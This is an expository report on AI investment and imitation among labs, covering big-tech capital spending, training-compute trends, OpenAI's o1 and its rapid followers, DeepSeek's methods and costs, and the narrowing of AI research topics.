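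ChatGPT did change Meta's plans. Zuckerberg said that Meta set up a second AI group after ChatGPT and the new image generators appeared, to build leading models and put them into its products. He increased the investment because he came to think that Meta's product would be "lame" by comparison if another company solved reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot. He was clearly citing competition as a reason to invest more, though by then Meta had already ordered many of the chips it needed.

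Zuckerberg was speaking in hindsight, on the day Meta released a new model, so he had a reason to present the purchase as foresight. But he also said the decision "came from being behind", which does not obviously flatter him.

His figures also show that the number of GPUs a company owns can be a poor guide to how many it uses to train its biggest models. Meta expected to own 350,000 by the end of 2024, but its two clusters for training those models had only 22,000 to 24,000 each. Much of the rest trained recommendation systems or served Meta's users.

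### Capital expenditure from 2020 to 2024

The table shows each company's cash spending on property and equipment, in billions of dollars, from its annual reports. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Apple's in September.

| Company | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 40.1 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 22.3 | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
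| Microsoft | 15.4 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Meta | 15.1 | 18.6 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 37.3 |
| **These four** | **93** | **125** | **150** | **140** | **217** |
| Apple | 7.3 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 9.4 |

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* dates the acceleration in capital expenditure to 2023, measuring it as a share of revenue. In dollars, the four largest spenders together spent less in 2023 than in 2022, and the big increase came in 2024. Much of the dip came from Amazon, which cut back after building many warehouses during the pandemic. The other three companies' total barely rose in 2023, then grew by more than half to $134 billion in 2024. That was slightly less than it would have reached if it had kept growing at its 2020 to 2022 pace.

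The companies changed what they bought before they changed how much they spent. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 to $18.4 billion a year later. Its customers evidently cut other spending to buy GPUs, and many of them were start-ups or smaller cloud companies outside the table. The delay in total spending would also be expected if companies made their decisions in 2023 and then had to wait for chips and buildings.

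The surge in capital expenditure came from fewer than six companies, in two of the ten years covered by *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. Across its sample of 510 companies, the paper finds no significant relationship between how far a company had adopted AI and its capital expenditure. Most companies that adopted AI rented it from a supplier, so any imitation among them shows up in the suppliers' spending, where it looks like customer demand.

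### Pichai on spending too little and too much

On 23 July 2024, an analyst asked Pichai whether Google might be building too much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just reported capital expenditure of $13.2 billion for the quarter, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Pichai answered that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", Fierce Network reported. According to the NZ Herald, he added that failing to invest enough to be at the front had a much more significant downside.

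His reasoning can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a large investment will prove necessary, *U* the loss if Google has built too little, and *O* the loss if it has built too much. Google should build whenever

*p* > *O* ÷ (*O* + *U*).

If the loss from underbuilding (*U*) is nine times the loss from overbuilding (*O*), Google should build whenever the chance that it will need the investment is above 10%. Pichai argued that *O* was small, because Google could use spare data centres for its other services.

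The remark about being at the front makes this an argument about rivalry, since the rest of it would also apply to a company with no competitors that expected a sudden rise in demand. Falling behind would hurt Google more if Microsoft and Meta have built a great deal than if they have held back, so each rival's investment raises *U* and lowers the degree of confidence Google needs. Unlike in an informational cascade, Google can follow this rule without believing that its rivals know anything it doesn't. Zuckerberg made a similar argument to Bloomberg that month. He saw a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but thought their spending was rational because the alternative was to be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

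Both men were publicly defending heavy spending. Meta's spending had already alarmed investors in April, as *You can't blame investors for being skeptical of Meta's enormous AI outlay* (Meyer, 2024) describes, so the two executives were at least not telling shareholders what they most wanted to hear.

Google could also cite growing demand. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes an analyst who thought that AI products had helped Google win cloud business. It also reports that Google's spending on building AI models had doubled in a year to $2.2 billion a quarter. That was much less than the $13.2 billion of capital expenditure, though the two figures overlap and don't measure quite the same thing. Google could have been racing to build the best model while needing most of its new data centres for other work.

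### Apple stays out

Apple is the clearest example of a company that did not follow. Its capital expenditure fell by 14% in its 2024 financial year, while Microsoft's rose by 58%. Apple could easily have afforded more, since it spent about $95 billion on share buybacks that year, ten times its capital expenditure.

Apple did build language models, but it chose a smaller model than Meta or OpenAI and relied on other companies for some of the technology. Epoch AI estimates that AFM-server, the larger of the two models Apple described in July 2024, took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Meta had used nearly nine times as much for Llama 3.1 405B, released six days earlier, and OpenAI had used five times as much for GPT-4. Apple trained AFM-server on Google's chips, and had agreed in June to let iPhone users pass questions to ChatGPT.

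Apple's lack of cloud customers may explain its restraint, but the rivalry explanation fits equally well. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and ChatGPT runs on iPhones, so ChatGPT did not threaten Apple's sales as it threatened Google's search advertising. Apple's restraint counts more heavily against information-based imitation, because Apple could see ChatGPT's popularity as well as anyone and still did not start a huge building programme.

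Meta had no large cloud business either, yet it spent $37 billion in 2024. But Meta already needed GPUs to recommend posts and choose advertisements, while most of Apple's computing ran on its customers' own devices.

Apple's caution hurt its share price at first. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* describes how its shares fell in June 2025 after investors found its AI announcements disappointing. They then held up better than those of the heavy spenders when fears of an AI bubble spread at the end of that year. A chief executive could not have told from these share prices whether investors favored caution or heavy spending.

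### Did training compute grow faster?

Epoch AI's records can be used to check whether the compute used to train the largest models grew faster after the release of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of five a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

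GPT-3 seems to have come at the end of a period of faster growth in the largest language models. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models at each date slowed to about five times a year around the middle of 2020, very close to GPT-3's release. Language models had started small and had been catching up with the largest systems in other fields, such as game-playing programs. Once they had caught up, they could no longer grow by taking a larger share of existing hardware.

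The compute used to train models below the top ten may have started growing faster. Epoch AI found that training compute for all notable models grew 3.2 times a year up to June 2020, but 4.1 times a year when it included the next four years. Adding those years lowered the rate for models in the top ten by compute from 6.9 to 5.3 times a year. This would be expected if more developers were following the leaders while the leaders ran into higher costs. But Epoch AI found no strong evidence that growth among notable models had changed pace, though it could not rule out an acceleration.

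ChatGPT's effect is harder to measure because less time has passed since its release. From February 2022 to May 2024, compute grew an estimated 4.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8, so the growth rate could have fallen sharply or more than doubled. For a longer comparison, the table sets Epoch AI's estimates for four later models, each the largest known when it appeared, against GPT-3's compute projected forward at four and at five times a year.

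| Model | Published | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Forecast at 4× a year | Forecast at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 35 | 22 | 62 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 37 | 120 |

Every model falls between the two forecasts. The record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before it released ChatGPT, and by a factor of 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Even Colossus, which xAI built quickly to overtake its competitors, only returned the record to its earlier trend. In the 14 months before Grok 3, no published model is known to have exceeded Gemini Ultra's compute, although corporate spending rose sharply during that period.

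These estimates are rough because developers stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes even its most confident figures as accurate only to within a factor of three. Errors that large could hide a short burst of growth, but a lasting increase from fivefold to tenfold growth a year would have been hard to miss by 2025.

A steady rate is strong evidence against the idea that single demonstrations made the largest models grow much faster, but weaker evidence about what kept them growing. Maintaining that rate required a larger increase each year, so a company that could once have paid for the next increase out of a research budget eventually needed billions from investors. Growth might have slowed without ChatGPT.

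### Cheaper chips, longer runs and more money

A laboratory can use more compute by buying more chips, running them for longer or using faster ones. Epoch AI estimated that in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Because these rates multiply, their shares of the total growth are calculated from their logarithms. More chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

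Faster chips are not necessarily cheaper, so separating the effects of spending and technology also requires price data. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs, including electricity, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in compute since 2018 is a factor of about 4.2 a year, so each dollar bought roughly 1.7 times as much compute as it had the year before. On the same logarithmic basis, higher spending explains about 60% of the growth in compute and better value for money about 40%. These shares are approximate because the two studies cover different years.

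The 2.4-fold rise in costs already includes longer runs, because a run that lasts twice as long uses the same chips for twice the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that hardware costs rose more slowly, with the price of the leading machines growing 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Developers could therefore increase their compute considerably by running the machines they had for longer. But a run that lasts too long finishes with outdated chips and methods, and Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic.

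Cheaper hardware was thus an important cause over the long run, but it can't explain the surge after ChatGPT. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024. Alphabet nearly doubled its quarterly capital expenditure over almost exactly the same period.

The same page has the best evidence that ChatGPT did speed up purchases of AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the surge to demand for AI training and use after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to Nvidia's new H100. Since prices had barely moved, most of this growth must have come from higher spending.

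Chip sales could jump while the largest training runs grew at their old pace because most of the chips were used for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to answering customers' questions, running recommendation systems like Meta's and training smaller models. Some chips also went to new competitors. In March 2023, OpenAI had the only known model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but during 2024 developers announced about two more every month, and by June 2025 there were over 30.

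## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and DeepSeek

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model improved by training on problems and using more computation to answer each question, not only by training on more text. At least six other developers had comparable models within six months. One of them, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, used so little compute that investors briefly doubted whether American companies needed the data centres they were building. DeepSeek's success was also cheaper to copy than those laboratories had copied before.

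### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

o1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training makes the successful ones more likely. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported results on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The figure rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers.

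The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one plotted against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer each question. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The compute scales were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute by the same factor, but OpenAI left the numbers off. It also kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

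Competitors could still learn that the approach worked and that more compute kept improving the results. Norbert Wiener had thought this kind of secret worth keeping. The charts also gave companies a new reason to buy chips, because a model that thinks for longer uses more compute for every question a customer asks.

### Six followers in six months

The table counts from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1.

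| Model | Developer | Made public | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

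After GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published, 11 months passed before another developer announced a model with as many parameters, and Google took almost two years to announce PaLM. Competitors copied OpenAI's method for reasoning models faster, even though it was secret.

Following o1 took less computing power than following GPT-3, which explains much of the difference in lags. GPT-3's followers had to train a very large model from scratch, whereas o1's followers could start from language models they already had. DeepSeek's main reinforcement-learning run took less than 4% as many GPU hours as training the model it started from. The shorter lags therefore don't show that laboratories had become more eager to copy each other.

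Release dates are also a poor guide to when the work began or ended. According to word of mouth reported in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, although it released no reasoning model until February 2025. Others may have started before the announcement, since Reuters had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. DeepSeek had published the algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1.

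DeepSeek's algorithm therefore came from its own research, not from o1. But the first version of its R1 paper, from January 2025, credited the o1 series with introducing longer chains of thought as a way to get better answers. OpenAI had probably given DeepSeek a reason to expect success on a large scale.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, built R1 on V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

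*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company then turned V3 into a reasoning model. In the first experiment, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and ignored how the model had got there. Each answer then received a score relative to the other 15:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

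Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write ones like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Because each answer is scored against the others, DeepSeek didn't need to train a second large model to judge them, as an older method required.

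During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek hadn't told it to reason at length. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model before using it on V3, and its researchers wrote that the results gave them the confidence to scale up. So the company's own experiments also influenced its decision.

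R1 soon had imitators, because DeepSeek published the method and let anyone download the model. Huan Sun, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, thought almost all research in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from it. Several Chinese companies also began to release their models' parameters. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, which had been committed to keeping its models closed, cited DeepSeek when it changed its policy. Baidu's change is unusually clear evidence of imitation, because a better training method is no obvious reason for a company to give its model away.

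### What the $6 million paid for

News reports often gave DeepSeek's cost as less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) and covers V3, not R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a reduced version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said explicitly that its cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and test runs. The figure also doesn't include what the company spent on salaries or on buying chips. Cottier estimated that the whole GPT-3 project cost two to five times as much as the final training run. The same ratio would put V3 at $11 million to $28 million.

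DeepSeek did not publish R1's cost until September 2025. Reinforcement learning and preparing examples had taken another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same price per hour. This figure also excludes many costs, most importantly that of V3.

DeepSeek's figure for the GPU hours used to train V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict that a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million, and concludes that DeepSeek was still subject to the scaling laws. DeepSeek was nonetheless efficient. Meta needed 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as no better than V3.

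Costs had been falling quickly for everyone, however. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much every year and that each dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP. Together these cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.9 a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $40 million training GPT-4 and finished about 28 months before DeepSeek released V3. If costs fell by a factor of 3.9 a year, an equally good model would have cost about $1.7 million by the end of 2024. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million, roughly three times that, on a better one. The figures for GPT-4 and V3 don't cover quite the same things, but V3's cost was much less of a break with the trend than it seemed.

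### Investors panic and companies keep spending

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Broadcom, another chip company, also fell by 17%, and the cloud company Oracle fell by 14%. Investors feared that if a good model cost so little, the big technology companies would buy fewer chips.

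DeepSeek had published its $5.576 million figure a month earlier. Between then and that Monday, it released R1, and its app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Many investors were evidently reacting more to the attention, or to each other, than to new facts about cost.

The companies that bought the chips behaved quite differently. The table compares their spending plans before and after the fall in share prices.

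| Company | Before 27 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 | Unchanged |
| Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | Unchanged in January, then $64–72 billion in April |
| Alphabet | An increase, with no figure | $75 billion in 2025 |
| Amazon | An increase, with no figure | More than $100 billion in 2025 |

None of the four cut its plan. Alphabet's figure was 43% above its 2024 spending and well above the roughly $60 billion analysts had expected, according to TechCentral. Goldman Sachs had estimated the four companies' 2025 spending at $270 billion, Sherwood News reported. By 7 February, the companies' own forecasts totalled more than $320 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). The two totals may differ in how they count Amazon's warehouses, so the gap is only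 a rough measure of how far the plans exceeded expectations.

### Why a cheap success did not lower spending

The companies may already have made their decisions. Microsoft gave its $80 billion figure on 3 January, before R1 was released, and Meta announced its plan on 24 January, three days before the crash. Alphabet and Amazon reported within two weeks of the crash, which left little time to redesign a building programme. Their planned spending exceeded analysts' forecasts, but that doesn't show that they had raised their own plans. When asked about DeepSeek on 29 January, Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early" to know what it meant for capital expenditure, The Stack reported.

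This explanation works only for the first few weeks. Meta raised its spending plan in April, after three months to reconsider. A year after the crash, companies had had plenty of time to change course, yet Angelo (2026) reported 2026 spending plans of nearly $185 billion at Alphabet, $200 billion at Amazon and up to $135 billion at Meta.

Executives argued that efficiency would increase the demand for compute. Nadella expected "exponentially more demand" as AI became cheaper, To Vima (2025) reported, and Pichai made a similar case. Whether they were right depends on how strongly customers respond to lower costs. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for each answer by a factor of *k*, and that companies pass on the saving, so that customers ask for *k*^*e* times as many answers. Total demand for compute then changes by a factor of

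*k*^(*e* − 1).

If *k* is 10 and *e* is 1.2, demand for compute grows by almost 60%. If *e* is 0.8, it falls by more than a third. The executives were in effect claiming that *e* is greater than 1. This suited their companies, which rent out computers and had just told shareholders they were building more of them. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor also told clients on the day of the crash that the industry would want more compute, though they were recommending Nvidia's shares at the time.

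Companies may also have worried more about rivals than about waste. Pichai had argued six months earlier that building too little was a greater risk than building too much, and DeepSeek's success strengthened that argument by adding a competitor. Zuckerberg's case for spending also depended on competition. He thought heavy investment would be a strategic advantage over time and would let Meta offer a better service than companies whose business could not support the cost.

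Spending totals can't distinguish between these last two explanations, since spending would rise under both. But the companies' response is evidence against one simple form of the imitation hypothesis. If they had copied whatever a successful rival did, they should have cut their budgets after DeepSeek's success. Zuckerberg did tell investors that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances, but Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected the company to eventually spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure.

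The episode also makes it unlikely that the spending rested on an informational cascade. Cascades are fragile, so if there had been one, at least one of the four companies should have hesitated at the bad news, as their shareholders did. However, DeepSeek's result was bad news for large budgets only if efficiency replaces compute, and the executives had reasons to think it doesn't.

### Why efficiency can help the biggest spenders

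Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how cheaper training can leave the leading developers ahead. Cheaper training has what they call an access effect, because more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. But it also has a performance effect, because every developer gets a better model for the same money. A company with ten times DeepSeek's budget can use DeepSeek's methods too, and so train a better model than DeepSeek can.

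Both effects give a leader reason to keep spending. The access effect brings competitors closer to the leader's current model, and the performance effect makes the leader's next large training run more productive. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which better models are not much more useful, as happened long ago with recognising handwritten digits.

Gundlach and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink even without a sharp ceiling. They use a formula like DeepMind's, in which the loss of a well-designed model is

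1.7 + 1070 × *C*^−0.155,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP. If a small laboratory has 4 × 10^22 FLOP and a large one has ten times as much, their losses differ by about 0.10. When both have a hundred times more compute, the difference is only 0.05. In time, they argue, even companies whose budgets grow much faster than everyone else's will have little advantage.

The disagreement is about whether a small difference in loss matters. It might matter little for summarising an email but a great deal for proving a difficult theorem. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, such as o1 and R1, because these models can go beyond imitating human text.

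### Catching up with less compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked at how laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute try to keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A smaller laboratory can invent better methods, as DeepSeek did, but so can a larger one, which has more compute for testing ideas and can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A smaller laboratory can also gain knowledge by hiring from a leading one, but leading laboratories hire from smaller ones too.

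Published results help rival laboratories, which put more effort into something once they know it is possible. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its unveiling and before DeepMind had published most of the details. But copying doesn't remove the need for research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own.

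Distillation favours followers more than any other method. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and so gets some of that model's abilities without repeating all the work. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. It had trained V3 on 3,700 times as much text. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters kept a surprising amount of R1's ability, scoring 72.6% on AIME compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

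Distillation can be a form of copying without permission. OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' answers. DeepSeek's researchers told their paper's reviewers that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though V3 had been trained on web pages that probably included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, couldn't rule out that R1 had been trained on such examples, but he thought DeepSeek's method was good enough to work without them because other laboratories had since got similar results. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way.

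Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

### The gap in December 2026

Most of the leading laboratories with less compute release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

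The lag of open models behind closed ones has varied without a clear trend. On the day of release it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. These figures may understate the lag, because developers of open models can prepare for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may reach a score privately before they release a model.

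A rough calculation shows how much followers gain by copying. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth about 2.8 times as much each year, so the leaders' effective compute grows 12.6 times a year. A laboratory with a tenth of their compute and equally good methods should be about 11 months behind. A lag of four months corresponds to only a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute, so the follower must have made up the remaining factor of about four in other ways, which agrees with Epoch AI's judgement. The longer lags found on private tests would mean that followers had made up much less.

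### Chip restrictions

DeepSeek's small budget was partly a result of export bans. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022 and extended the ban to the H800 in 2023. The H800 passes data to other chips more slowly than the H100, so DeepSeek wrote software that let its chips keep calculating while they exchanged data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had "never been the problem", and that the bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek therefore differs from Apple, which could have bought far more chips and chose not to.

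The restrictions also make Chinese spending a poor measure of how much Chinese companies wanted to follow American ones. A laboratory that wanted to match OpenAI's compute could not legally import the chips it needed. It could smuggle them, rent them in data centres abroad or use Chinese ones, which were not as good. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as proof that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the best. But DeepSeek's chief executive complained about the controls even after the company had successfully trained V3's predecessors, which suggests that they hindered its work.

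Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown somewhat by April 2026, but the gap in ability had not changed much. It thought Chinese laboratories were unlikely to narrow the gap in the next two or three years, because American companies were building far larger data centres and China could not quickly produce enough chips of its own. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI suggested that the gap might already be widening.

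## 2012 to 2026: where academic and industrial research turned

AI research became more varied for about five years after AlexNet, then stopped diversifying even though the number of papers kept growing. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a site for sharing work before peer review. They used a program to sort the vocabulary of the abstracts into more than 550 topics, and measured how evenly the papers covered those topics and how much the topics differed from one another.

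One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, adds up *p* × *q* × *d* for every pair of topics, where *p* and *q* are the two topics' shares of all research and *d* is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Two topics at a distance of 1 give an index of 0.25 if each has half the research, but 0.09 if one has 90% of it. Two equal topics at a distance of 0.2, which means they are close together, give 0.05.

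By this measure, and by a simpler one of how evenly papers covered the topics, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and was flat from 2017. A third measure, which ignores how popular each topic is, mostly levelled off earlier. These dates don't fit the idea that each success of a larger model narrowed research. Diversity grew after AlexNet, as researchers took neural networks into new areas, and stopped growing about three years before GPT-3.

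Later data show a clearer concentration. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took ten distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and close to 1 if a few keywords make up almost all uses. The coefficient hardly moved between 1990 and 2017, even after AlexNet, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017.

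AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same eight years. Across the whole period, Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 moves by researchers from one field to another, and 53.8% of these were into AI. At most 46.2% could have been out of AI, so moves into the field exceeded moves out by at least about 70,000.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the range of topics in physics and mathematics stayed almost the same after 2022, while computer science concentrated on areas such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

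Language models took up a larger share of AI conference papers after 2022, but work on other subjects also grew. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, which raised their share from under 4% to 19%. The conferences also accepted about 16,000 papers without that keyword in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2022, though some older topics, such as machine translation, stopped growing.

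The keyword makes the change look more sudden than it was. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues found in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) that 46.7% of the papers added in 2021 to the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, cited Google's language model BERT. Many researchers were using language models before they made them the subject of their papers.

### The compute divide

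AlexNet changed who published AI research as well as what they published. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) compares ten AI conferences with 47 from other parts of computer science, using 171,394 papers from 2000 to 2019. It uses trends at the other conferences to estimate how many papers each group of organisations would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012.

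Large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about six fewer. Those ranked 51 to 200 showed no clear change. As a check, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis as if the breakthrough had come in 2009, and found no effect on the large companies.

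Ahmed and Wahed called the gap the "compute divide" because they attributed it partly to unequal access to computing power. But large companies also had more data and could pay researchers more. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, though successful groups may also find it easier to get computing power.

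The organisations that became more prominent worked on a narrower range of subjects than others. Klinger and colleagues compared equal samples of papers with and without company authors and found less variety in the company papers by every measure they used. Companies concentrated on language, images and the hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health, ethics and other AI methods. Some leading American universities that often worked with companies, including MIT and Stanford, also researched a relatively narrow range of subjects.

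Company papers were also influential. They received about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and date. Other researchers may have followed the companies' agenda, or the companies may have done better work. The study can't separate these explanations.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

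Many language researchers did not share the enthusiasm for scale that they saw in others. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 people who had recently published in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Participants in this NLP Community Metasurvey gave their own opinions and guessed how many others would agree.

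| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

These mistakes could affect what people study. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic because it seems unpopular with reviewers. If enough people do this, a field can concentrate on scale even though most of its members think scale already gets too much attention. Unlike firms in an informational cascade, these researchers could follow others without being persuaded that the others are right.

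The design of the survey may have exaggerated some of the gaps. Respondents chose their guesses from five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and anyone who was unsure could pick the middle one, which would pull the average towards 50%. But cautious guessing cannot explain why respondents underestimated support for the view that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning. Half of them held that view, so cautious guesses would have brought the average closer to the true figure, yet it was at least 12 points too low.

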